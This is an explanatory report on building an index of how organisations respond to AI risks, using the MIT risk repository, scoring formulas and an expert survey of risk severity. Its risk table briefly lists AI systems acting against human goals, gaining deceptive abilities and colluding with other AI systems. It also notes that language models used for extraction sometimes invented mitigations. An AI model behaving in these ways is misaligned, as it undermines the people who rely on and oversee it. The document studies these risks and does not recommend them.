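# An AI risk index: tracking who does what about AI risks, and why organisations adopt or neglect safety measures

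## What an AI risk index is and where the idea came from

An AI risk index is a structured record of how named organisations respond to a fixed list of risks from artificial intelligence. Its purpose is to show which actors are doing what about which risks, and where nobody is acting. An actor is any organisation whose choices affect a risk, such as a company that builds AI models, a bank that uses them or a regulator that writes rules for both.

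An AI risk index is easiest to picture as a grid. Each row is a risk, each column is an actor, and each cell records what researchers could find about that actor's response to that risk. An empty row means researchers found no response to that risk from any actor in the grid. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets 24 risks against 200 of the world's largest companies, which makes 4,800 cells without counting any governments. An index can include a single summary score, as a price index does, but does not need one. *Unmitigated?* reports percentages and averages for groups of companies instead of ranking individual companies.

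An AI risk index differs from several similar kinds of record. A list of risks supplies only the rows of the grid. An incident database collects past harms, so it has no entries for a danger that has yet to cause harm. It might also show a rise in AI-assisted scams without showing whether any bank has done anything about them. A ranking of countries by AI capacity compares things such as research talent, investment and computing power, so a country could come first and have done very little about the risks.

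The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the research programme behind most of the work in this section, keeps these records in separate datasets. Its senior investigator, Neil Thompson, describes them in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the US standards agency NIST. The risk list sets out what the risks are, the incident tracker records which harms are already occurring, the governance map shows which laws cover which risks, and the "AI Risk Index" shows how organisations are responding. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the tracker holds over 1,400 incidents and the map more than 1,000 laws, standards and policies. MIT FutureTech's job advertisement *Senior Researcher* adds two questions that bear directly on an index: which mitigations (actions meant to make a risk less likely or less harmful)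 organisations neglect, and how the picture changes over time. Answering the second requires filling in the same grid more than once.

### The list of risks

An index needs a fixed set of rows, but writers on AI risk do not agree on one. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking sensitive details from its training data or to people's freedom from government surveillance. If two companies report that they protect privacy, a researcher cannot tell from the word alone whether their statements belong in the same row.

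Their answer, the MIT AI Risk Repository, is the list that researchers have used most for tracking responses. It combines existing lists. In April 2024 the team searched academic databases and preprint servers for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. These searches, along with citation searches and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that used their decisions to move likely candidates to the front of the queue, which let them stop after 7,945 records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts kept recommending documents until December 2025, and 31 of those also qualified.

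The team extracted 1,725 risks from the resulting 74 documents, keeping the original wording where possible. To sort them, the researchers started with an existing classification and changed its categories where the risks fit poorly. They classified 1,506 entries (87 per cent); the rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk. A second classification sorts the entries by cause, based on whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The first classification, which sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 categories, is more useful for an index.

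| Domain | Risk category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination | AI treats people or groups unequally, often by race or gender |
| | Toxic content | AI exposes users to hateful, violent, illegal or otherwise harmful material |
| | Unequal performance | AI works less well for some groups than for others |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy | AI leaks sensitive data or infers it without consent |
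| | AI security vulnerabilities | Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems, software tools or hardware |
| Misinformation | False information | AI inadvertently produces or spreads false claims |
| | Loss of consensus reality | Personalised AI-generated misinformation erodes a shared picture of the world |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence | People use AI for propaganda, surveillance or censorship at scale |
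| | Weapons and cyberattacks | People use AI to attack computers, or to develop or use weapons |
| | Fraud and scams | People use AI to cheat, impersonate, blackmail or manipulate others |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust or depend on AI too much |
| | Loss of human agency | People hand key decisions to AI and lose control |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation | AI concentrates power in those who own or control it |
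| | Inequality and unemployment | AI replaces jobs or makes them worse |
| | Devaluation of human creativity | AI reproduces art, writing or invention and undercuts human effort |
| | Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race ahead at the expense of safety |
| | Governance failure | Rules and oversight fail to keep pace |
| | Environmental harm | Data centres and hardware consume energy and materials |
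| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI misalignment | AI systems act against human goals or values |
| | Dangerous capabilities | AI systems gain abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could enable mass harm |
| | Capability and robustness | AI fails to perform reliably when conditions vary |
| | Transparency and interpretability | People cannot understand or explain an AI system's decisions |
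| | AI welfare | Ethical questions about AI systems that might be sentient |
| | Multi-agent risks | Interacting AI systems produce conflict, collusion or cascading failures |

The repository has grown fast. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) began with 777 risks from 43 documents. By the following spring, the count on the project's sign-up form for collaborators (MIT AI Risk Repository) was over 1,000 risks from 56 documents, though the third version of April 2025 had already passed that number. In December 2025, *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) announced a fourth version, which added nine documents and about 200 entries. The project's main page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative), now lists more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

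The team read more documents, and different documents often describe the same risk in different words, so that increase does not mean the danger has doubled. There were 23 categories in 2024, and the only addition since then is multi-agent risks. This stability is useful for an index, which cannot show progress if its categories keep changing.

The main argument for using this list is its breadth. The 74 documents touch on 8 of the 24 categories on average, and the fullest reaches 20, so an index built on any one of them would miss at least four categories. But the repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so a simple count of filled cells gives AI welfare the same weight as weapons and cyberattacks. Some risks also span several domains. A warning about AI-written phishing emails could plausibly go under fraud or cyberattacks, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested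 whether independent users would sort new risks the same way.

### How the idea developed

Alexander Saeri, a behavioural scientist who had advised governments and large organisations, posed the question behind the index in a 2022 essay on AI governance: "WHO needs to do WHAT differently". He argued that policies and pledges improve matters only through what particular people and organisations then do, and that actions have the advantage of being countable. His essay applied the question to a single practice, how AI developers keep audit trails, whereas an index applies it to every risk and every important actor.

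Saeri then joined Peter Slattery, Thompson and others on the repository, and the team planned the next step from the start. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, announced at the launch in August 2024 that experts would first rank the risks and that the researchers would then review public documents from influential AI developers and large companies. Thompson described the list as a checklist for finding shortcomings in organisations' responses, such as many organisations working on one risk while an equally important one was neglected. Similarly, in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery gave the team's own research into how organisations respond as one of three reasons for building the repository.

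That research became the University of Queensland's *AI Risk Index* project, a subaward from MIT running from 2024 to 2027 and subtitled "Assessing influential organizations' responses to risks from artificial intelligence". The first step was to rank the risks, through a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. When MIT Sloan publicised the results in June 2026, it still described the document review as the next phase, now with the more specific aim of examining whether organisations' responses are proportionate to the experts' concern. Slattery told MIT Sloan that a key purpose of the work was to figure out "who needs to do what differently", which is almost word for word the question Saeri asked four years earlier.

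The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page now lists the index as an "Organizational AI Risk Review", an assessment of how companies and other organisations are responding to AI risks, though Thompson's slides for NIST still use the older name. Saeri and colleagues reported the review's first full results in October 2026. They compare their work to the early days of climate reporting, when researchers gathered companies' scattered voluntary statements before any common framework existed. A task force recommended a shared format in 2017, and mandatory international standards later incorporated it.

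The MIT project so far covers only listed companies, which is less than it planned. Saeri and colleagues picked companies by stock-market value in December 2025. This left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which develop some of the most capable models but were not listed at the time. Governments and regulators are also missing. Thompson says the team would like help covering both, along with what companies do in private.

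### Kinds of actor

The columns need as much thought as the rows, because different organisations need to respond to the same risk in different ways. Saeri and colleagues imagine a hospital and a retailer that use the same image-recognition model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer and may harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin. The retailer uses it to process returned goods and may lose money to fraudsters who exploit its weaknesses. Both control how they use the model but not how its developer trained it.

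Thompson arranges the actors in a chain. Infrastructure providers supply the computing power, cloud services or data that AI runs on. His example is Microsoft's Azure, and Saeri and colleagues add chip companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. General-purpose AI developers, such as OpenAI or Alphabet, create models that can be used for many different tasks. Specialised developers build systems for one application, as Zest AI does for lending decisions. Deployers use AI in their own work, products or services, and users are the people and businesses who receive those products. Customers and members of the public may be affected without using any of them. Governance actors, which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, oversee the whole chain.

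One organisation can hold several of these roles. Thompson's slides list JPMorgan Chase as a deployer, for its fraud detection, while the company review lists it as a specialised developer. Nearly all of the 100 largest companies deploy AI in some form, so classing a company as a deployer does little to distinguish it from the others. Thompson judges how much to expect of an actor by asking whether it should address the risk, whether it can, and whether its choices cause or reduce the harm.

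### Levels of response

A five-level scale is more useful in each cell than a yes or no, which would count a sentence in an annual report the same as a working safeguard. The levels are nothing found, acknowledged, committed to act, action reported, and action verified by an outsider.

If researchers assessing a bank on fraud and scams find no mention of AI-assisted fraud in its documents, they mark the cell "nothing found", a result that depends on how they searched as well as on the bank. If the annual report warns that criminals use AI to write convincing phishing emails, the bank has acknowledged the risk. Saeri and colleagues count as an acknowledgement any public statement by a company that an AI risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it describes a response. A promise to introduce call-back checks on large transfers next year is a commitment. A later statement that the checks are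 running is a reported action, and it becomes a verified action once an independent auditor tests the checks.

Even then, the checks may not work. The auditor can confirm that staff ring customers back, but the fraudsters may have moved to another channel. Showing that an action is effective requires evidence about the harm itself, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative tells users of its data to separate mitigations from evidence that they work.

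Organisations can also move back down the scale. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, had found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. An index that had recorded those commitments and never rechecked them would now be wrong. An acknowledgement of a risk is even weaker evidence than a commitment. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental reporting in which companies disclosed information strategically instead of changing what they did. The scale measures what outsiders can see, and a company may manage a risk well but keep quiet about it to protect a competitive advantage, so a low level does not prove neglect.

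So far the MIT review reaches only the second level for each risk. The team recorded mitigations and meant to link each one to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail. This limits what anyone can conclude from an index's coverage, the share of risks or actors for which researchers find some response, because even full coverage could consist entirely of acknowledgements. An index also needs an account of why organisations behave as they do, because a table of gaps doesn't explain them. A cell may be empty because nobody at the company knows how to deal with the risk, or because they all know how but doing so would reduce sales.

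## How an index could be built and what data it would need

Each cell of the grid needs a level of response, the evidence for that level and the date of the evidence. The five levels run from 0 (nothing found) to 4 (action verified by an outsider). The table below covers three risks and two invented banks, firm A and firm B. The weight after each risk is also invented and represents the risk's severity.

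| Risk (weight) | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks (0.5) | **1.** Annual report warns that hackers use AI (March 2026) | **2.** AI policy promises yearly drills against AI-assisted attacks (June 2026) |
| Fraud and scams (0.3) | **0.** No mention in annual report, AI policy or website (searched September 2026) | **2.** AI policy promises to screen calls for cloned voices (June 2026) |
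| Environmental harm (0.2) | **4.** Outside auditor confirms lower energy use in the bank's data centres (May 2026) | **0.** No mention in annual report, AI policy or website (searched September 2026) |

The evidence should include a copy of the passage as well as a link, because companies rewrite their web pages. Readers can then check firm B's promise about cloned voices and object if they think it is too vague to score a 2.

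### Filling in the table

People who rank countries by innovation or health have faced many of these choices before. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced by the OECD with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a detailed guide to building a composite indicator, a single score that combines many separate measures. The first of its ten steps is to define what the score should measure, since "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured".

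An AI risk index measures how organisations respond to risks, so its score should not include incident counts. Adding them would be similar to the mistake in an example the OECD gives, an innovation index that adds research spending, an input, to the number of new products, an output. A bank with many reported AI scams may have weak defences, or it may just have more customers and report more honestly. Incident counts are more useful outside the score, to check whether higher levels of response are associated with less harm.

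The choice of actors should start from the risks. For each risk, researchers can list the organisations whose decisions do most to cause or prevent the harm, then include every organisation that appears on any list. Choosing by size is simpler. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, covers 25 large technology companies and 25 large companies from other industries. This kind of rule is easy to defend but can miss important developers, as the MIT company review missed OpenAI and Anthropic. Whatever the rule, the list needs to stay fairly stable. If ten companies that disclose nothing drop out, coverage rises even though no company has done more, so an index that adds or removes actors should also report results for the original group.

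The 24 MIT categories are a reasonable set of rows, but some are too broad to be given a single level. For example, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both hacking and biological weapons, but Firm B's drills against hackers don't address biological weapons. Researchers can split such a row in two, then merge the halves when they compare their results with other MIT data.

The index also needs rules for what counts as a response. Thompson shows a passage on cyber risk in which a company explains that criminals use AI to scale up scams and phishing, and that AI can introduce new weaknesses. The passage touches on fraud, cyberattacks and AI security vulnerabilities. It seems fair to credit the company with acknowledging all three, but a promise or an action should count only for the risks it would plausibly reduce. Two people should code each passage separately, and their rate of agreement should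 be published with the index.

The choice of documents affects the levels too. Partnership on AI read only formal reports, not websites or public relations material, while the MIT team also read web pages. Web pages often have more detail, but companies face more legal risk for errors in formal reports, so the evidence entry should include the type of document. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, notes that the regulator has repeatedly warned companies to disclose AI risks more accurately and that misleading AI claims have led to enforcement and lawsuits. Recording how many documents the team read also helps. Thompson's team found between 1 and 16 documents on AI risks and mitigations per company, and a company that publishes 16 has many more chances to mention a risk than a company that publishes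 one.

Missing evidence is harder to deal with. If the researchers read everything firm B publishes and found nothing about energy, the firm scores level 0 on that risk. If they could not read its documents because nobody on the team knew the language, the risk needs a separate mark, "not assessed". A risk the firm has no influence over should be marked "not applicable".

Statisticians often fill gaps with estimates based on similar cases, but most of their methods assume that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value. The OECD gives the example of rich households being less likely to report their income. A company that has done little about a risk may likewise publish less about it, and no statistical test can show whether this has happened. It is safer to calculate the score twice, with the unassessed cells at 0 and then at 4, and publish the range.

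Listed companies publish annual reports, so a full review once a year suits them. AI developers can change a safety policy whenever they release a model, so their entries need checking at each major release. According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), 72 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500 share index now flag AI as a material risk, up from 12 per cent in 2023. An index last updated in 2023 would therefore have been badly wrong two years later. Each edition should remain available so that readers can see when an organisation has broken an earlier promise.

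### From levels to a score

A summary score for an actor is the sum of weight times level, divided by the highest sum the actor could have reached:

$$S_a=\frac{\sum_r w_r x_{ar}}{4\sum_r w_r}$$

Here $x_{ar}$ is the level of actor $a$ on risk $r$, $w_r$ is the weight of that risk, and 4 is the top level. A score of 0 means researchers found nothing on any risk, and a score of 1 means verified action on all of them.

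With the severity weights, firm A scores (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 4) / 4 = 0.325. Firm B scores (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0) / 4 = 0.40 and ranks first. If all three risks count equally, firm A has 5 points out of 12, or 0.42, and firm B has 4, or 0.33, so the order reverses even though neither firm has changed what it does.

The OECD points out that equal weights are still weights, and that they can hide the lack of any better basis for choosing them. Their effect also depends on how the list divides up the risks. The MIT list has six categories in its domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm and two in its misinformation domain. If every category counts equally, socioeconomic and environmental harm gets 25 per cent of the score and misinformation about 8 per cent. If every domain counts equally, each misinformation category counts three times as much as a category of socioeconomic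 and environmental harm. Overlapping categories also distort the score, since a company may earn points in three of them for one good paragraph about cyber risk.

Severity weights can come from surveys of experts. In one method, each expert divides 100 points among the items. The OECD advises using this method for at most 10 to 12 items, so experts would have to divide the points among the seven domains first. Comparing risks two at a time is easier, but 24 categories make 276 pairs. Experts may also give a risk extra points because they think too little is being done about it. The index would then count neglect twice, once in the weight and once in the level.

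The weights in this formula also determine how much action on one risk can make up for inaction on another. Under the severity weights, one level on cyberattacks is worth two and a half levels on environmental harm. The person who chose 0.5 and 0.2 probably only meant that cyberattacks matter more. Firm A gets more than half of its points from its audited energy savings, which do not help a customer who has lost money to voice-cloning fraud.

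A geometric mean, which multiplies the levels instead of adding them, makes this kind of compensation harder. But a single zero makes the whole score zero, so both banks, which each have one, score 0. In a table where "nothing found" is common, almost every actor would tie for last place. Researchers could avoid the zeros by adding 1 to every level, but the choice of 1 would be arbitrary.

A more basic problem with this arithmetic is that the levels are in order, but nobody knows the distances between them. Moving from an acknowledgement to a promise might take an afternoon, while moving from a reported action to a verified one might take a year and require an auditor. If verified action counted as 6 instead of 4, with the other levels unchanged, firm A would score 0.28 and firm B 0.27 under the severity weights. Firm A would lead again, although the evidence and the order of the levels had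 not changed.

The OECD describes a method that uses only the order of the levels. It compares two actors on each risk and gives that risk's weight to the actor with the higher level, or splits the weight if they tie. Firm B is ahead on cyberattacks and fraud, so it beats firm A by 0.8 to 0.2 with the severity weights and by two-thirds to one-third with equal weights. This method suits a five-level scale better than an average does, but it ignores the size of each lead, so firm A's four-level advantage on environmental harm counts the same as a one-level advantage would. It also becomes hard to compute as actors are added, since ten actors can be ranked in 3,628,800 different orders. The comparisons can also be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

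### Adding responsibility

So far the formula expects the same of everybody. A factor for responsibility, $q_{ar}$, changes that. It runs from 0, where the actor has no responsibility for the risk, to 1, where it has full responsibility:

$$S_a=\frac{\sum_r w_r q_{ar} x_{ar}}{4\sum_r w_r q_{ar}}$$

Suppose firm A owns its data centres, while firm B rents all its computing from a cloud provider. If researchers decide that firm B has no responsibility for the energy its provider uses, they set its factor for environmental harm to 0 and leave its other factors at 1. Firm B's score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and its geometric mean is no longer zero. Somebody could fairly object that a large customer can choose a cleaner provider. If researchers set the factor to 0.5 to reflect this, firm B scores 0.44.

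Any such factor can be disputed, and companies will have good reason to argue for a lower one. Thompson's three tests of obligation, ability and influence at least give the argument a structure. He also suggests looking for underinvestment where an actor has high responsibility for a risk but is not very vulnerable to it, since others would bear most of the harm. Scores for actors with different factors measure different things, so comparisons are fairest between actors with the same role.

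The same calculation can be done for each row, which is more useful for finding gaps. Across the two banks, fraud and scams has 2 of a possible 8 points (0.25), and cyberattacks has 3 of 8 (0.375). Environmental harm has 4 of 8 if both banks are responsible for it, and 4 of 4 if only firm A is. On this measure fraud needs the most attention, which the ranking of the two banks does not show.

### Testing whether the result holds

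The table below shows the results for the two banks. The pairwise comparison figures are shares of the total weight, so they are not on the same scale as the scores.

| Method | Firm A | Firm B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.42 | 0.33 | A |
| Severity weights | 0.325 | 0.40 | B |
| Geometric mean, either set of weights | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Severity weights, verified action counts as 6 | 0.28 | 0.27 | A |
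| Severity weights, fraud left out | 0.46 | 0.36 | A |
| Severity weights, firm B not responsible for energy | 0.325 | 0.50 | B |
| Pairwise comparison, severity weights | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |

A small change in the weights can change the ranking. If the weight on environmental harm rises from 0.20 to 0.26 and the other two weights shrink in proportion, firm A overtakes firm B. Missing evidence also makes scores less certain. If researchers had been unable to assess firm B on environmental harm, its score under the severity weights could lie between 0.40 and 0.60.

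Rankings in real indices also change with the weights and the method of averaging. The OECD tested the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, using eight measures and 23 countries. South Korea came fifth with equal weights. It came second with weights from expert comparisons, which favoured technology exports and university enrolment, at least one of which was a strength for Korea. With equal weights and a geometric mean, it fell to sixteenth. Korea's figure for internet diffusion was far below the leaders', and very low values pull a geometric mean down sharply.

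The OECD recommends varying all the doubtful choices at once. A computer picks a set of weights, a way of combining the measures, a treatment of missing data and perhaps a measure to leave out, then calculates the ranking. It repeats this thousands of times with different choices. Each actor ends up with a range of ranks, and the builders can work out which choice changes the ranking most. For an AI risk index, they should also vary the levels on which two coders disagreed. The index should not give a company a single rank, such as 21st, if its rank ranges from 5th to 60th.

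### Linking responses to risks

A response belongs in a cell only if it addresses that cell's risk, but much of what organisations publish is too general to show which risks it addresses. A company may report that it has an AI ethics board without explaining what the board reviews. If researchers counted the board as a response to all 24 risks, one committee would fill the company's whole column, but if they left it out, the index might omit real work. They could instead record general measures in a separate row and move them to a particular risk only when there is evidence of a link.

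*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a July 2025 post by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, explains that linking mitigations to risks matters because an actor worried about misinformation would probably need a different mitigation from one worried about dangerous capabilities. This requires a list of mitigations, a list of risks and a map between them. The list of mitigations now exists in draft. For a December paper with the same title, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted 815 of them into four categories and 23 subcategories.

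| Category | Mitigations | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Board oversight; risk management; conflict-of-interest protections; whistleblower protection; safety decision frameworks; environmental impact management; societal impact assessment |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model and infrastructure security; model alignment; model safety engineering; content safety controls |
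| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing; data governance; access management; staged deployment; post-deployment monitoring; incident response and recovery |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | System documentation; risk disclosure; incident reporting; governance disclosure; third-party system access; user rights and recourse |

The team grouped the mitigations from four initial documents, then revised the groups three times as new mitigations failed to fit. They tried sorting by risk, which would have suited an index best, but more of the mitigations fit a combination of two other schemes: the stage of an AI system's life at which the measure applies, and whether it acts on the technology or on people. A researcher can therefore use the categories to identify what kind of measure a company has taken, but not which risk, and so which row of the index, it belongs under.

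Seven of the 13 documents explicitly connect their mitigations to risks, two only imply the connection through their wording, and four make no connection. One of the seven matches a system for checking an AI model's alignment to the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Researchers could use links like this one to start a map of which mitigations address which risks, then ask experts to fill in the rest.

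The draft taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* already offers a common vocabulary. For example, "access management" includes checks on customers' identities and bans on certain high-stakes uses. If one company reports "know-your-customer checks" and another "user verification", a coder can put both under that heading. A regulator could also use the subcategories to turn a vague duty, such as applying appropriate risk controls, into specific measures an inspector can look for.

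Some of the categories are very loose. All 13 documents mention risk management, but they differ on what it includes, and the MIT team worries that organisations could do almost anything and claim to be managing risk. The team could not classify 16 items, including some important ones. "Safety culture", for example, did not fit because it is a condition of an organisation and hard to turn into a single action. The sources also concentrate on the developers of the most capable models and contain much less about regulators, buyers or the people affected by the models.

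Only 9 of the 831 mitigations concern model alignment, the work of making an AI system follow human goals and values, while 127 concern testing and auditing. This difference doesn't show that alignment is less important or less common in practice. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the mitigations, so the totals depend heavily on how finely the officials who wrote them divided up their advice.

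The biggest gap for an index is evidence that mitigations work. Saeri and colleagues recorded which mitigations the documents propose, but did not assess their effectiveness, their cost or how they affect one another. An index could add a separate entry for the best evidence that a mitigation reduces harm, ranging from none, through expert opinion, to a controlled comparison. Thompson says his team would like to consult experts on the feasibility and cost of mitigations.

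The team's experience also suggests caution about filling in thousands of cells automatically. They had planned to rely heavily on language models to extract mitigations, but the models missed some, merged others and occasionally made them up. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. Comparing a sample of their output with a person's own reading would show whether they do.

### Joining the datasets

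The MIT team has begun to connect its collections. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a web tool that organises them under the same 24 risk categories. A user who selects fraud and scams sees the published risks, reported incidents and relevant laws on one page. Before the first version came out in April 2026, users had to search several databases separately.

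The tool puts the records side by side and leaves the reader to draw the connections, which Michaels and colleagues call "co-location rather than synthesis". They had reason to be cautious, because the incident data list each incident under one risk domain even when it spans several, and the collection of laws leans towards the United States. A risk with many incidents and few recorded laws might look neglected only because the collection is missing laws from other countries. The developers were still only exploring a systematic map from risks to mitigations.

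An index also needs a common identifier for each actor, which the risk categories cannot provide. Users can sort the MIT incidents by alleged developer and filter the laws by type of actor, such as deployer. The company review lists companies by name. To check whether a firm that promised to deal with fraud later appeared in fraud incidents, researchers must first match its name across the datasets, including subsidiaries and former names. This is tedious, but without it the index can describe a risk across the whole economy but cannot link one organisation's promises to later outcomes.

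### What data each kind of actor holds

Public documents are enough to fill in the lower levels of the scale, but the upper levels depend on records that organisations do not publish. Some useful data do not exist in comparable form.

| Actor | Usually public | Usually confidential | Rarely collected in comparable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure providers | Usage policies, sustainability reports | Customers' computing use, security breaches | How often providers stop a dangerous use |
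| General-purpose AI developers | Safety policies, model documentation, selected test results | Full test results, internal incidents, safety budgets | How much each safeguard reduces misuse |
| Specialised developers | Product descriptions, annual reports if listed | Error rates, tests for particular clients | Performance across all clients |
| Deployers | Annual reports, AI policies | Lists of AI systems in use, internal audits, near misses | Losses from AI failures |
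| Users and affected people | Court cases, reported incidents | Complaints to companies | Harms that nobody reports |
| Governments and regulators | Laws, guidance, enforcement decisions | Inspection findings | How many organisations comply |
| Investors | Some voting records and policies | Private talks with companies | Whether AI risk changed a decision to invest |
| Insurers | Some policy wording | Prices, claims, applicants' answers | AI's share of claims |
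| Auditors | Methods, some reports | Most reports to clients | How often clients fix the faults they find |
| Standards bodies | Standards, sometimes for a fee | Drafts and committee discussions | Who follows a standard in practice |

The last four kinds of actor matter because they can respond to risks themselves, for instance when an insurer refuses to cover a firm without fraud checks, and because they hold evidence about everyone else. An insurer that covers hundreds of banks could compare the claims of those that screen for cloned voices with the claims of those that don't. That would be better evidence of whether the screening works than annual reports are, although banks that screen may also be more careful in other ways. Auditors are best placed to provide level 4 evidence, but a client who pays for an audit can often decide whether anyone else sees it.

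Some of the confidential data could become usable without becoming public. Thompson's team hopes to survey organisations about what they do internally, and could promise to publish only group totals. An index could also accept confidential evidence that an independent reviewer has checked, as long as it marks those cells as ones readers cannot check themselves. Pressure from investors may lead organisations to disclose more. Partnership on AI's *Companies Are Using AI More Than Ever* notes that information important to other groups may interest investors too. For the data nobody collects, the first step would be to agree on a definition of an AI-related loss.

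### Publishing a score or only the table

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to combine separate measures into a single score. As the OECD describes the debate, supporters believe that a summary score can capture something real and is very good at getting the attention of journalists and policymakers. Opponents would stop at a good set of separate measures because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

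Critics of a score tend to underrate the case for it. Few people will read a table of 4,800 cells, and a minister or a company board will want to know who is doing well or badly. If the table is public, other people can calculate their own scores from it, possibly with worse weights and no mention of the uncertainty. An official score printed with its uncertainty range might do less harm.

But most readers don't look at the notes on method, as the OECD concedes, and a single number can hide a serious failing. Firm A's score of 0.325, for example, doesn't show that researchers found nothing on fraud. Companies might also pursue whichever points are easiest to earn. The current evidence is another reason not to use a score, because when public documents rarely support anything above level 1 for a particular risk, the score mostly measures how much companies write about AI.

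For now, the table is a better product than an official score, together with a count for each risk of how many actors have reached each level. Those counts need no weights and no assumptions about the distance between levels. Readers who want a ranking could set their own weights in an online version and see how the order changes. An official score would be easier to justify for actors with the same role, once enough of their cells are based on verified actions to make the differences between the actors meaningful.

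## What expert surveys say about priorities and responsibility

An index needs a standard to compare responses with, based on how serious each risk is and who should deal with it. If an index finds that 60 of 200 companies have responded to the risk of fraud and 10 to the risk of dangerous capabilities, the counts alone don't show whether 60 is enough, or whether the 10 are the companies that ought to be acting.

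We can judge how serious a familiar risk is by how often it has caused harm. A motor insurer can count last year's crashes and expect a similar number next year. There are partial records of cybercrime, but none of AI systems pursuing their own goals or of AI concentrating power in a few companies. Expert judgement has to make up for the missing data. It also helps decide who should act, which is partly a question of values that no count of past harms could settle.

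*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected these judgements through a Delphi study, a survey over several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, assessed the 24 MIT risks for the five years from late 2025 to late 2030.

### How the experts rated the risks

In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October and again in November, the researchers showed them charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments from other members. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group, and the repeated rounds let people who had misread a definition correct themselves.

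The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The full scale describes ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
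| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

One expert on discrimination put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe", which averages 3.3 on the five-point scale. This was for the "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new mitigations for AI. The experts then answered again for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For that scenario, the same expert lowered "severe" to 20 points.

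### The most severe risks

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within the five years. The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
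|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within this table means very little. Three risks tie for first place, the fifth is only 0.05 points behind, and the intervals overlap. An index's developers could reasonably check responses to these five first, but they could not use the ratings to argue that dangerous capabilities matter more than competitive dynamics. Some entries also overlap in content. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

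The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to lower the average severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. They still gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10 per cent. Two of those five, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), are not among the most severe risks under business as usual. The experts' comments suggest that these two risks persist because data centres will go on consuming energy and the gains from automation will go to whoever owns the systems.

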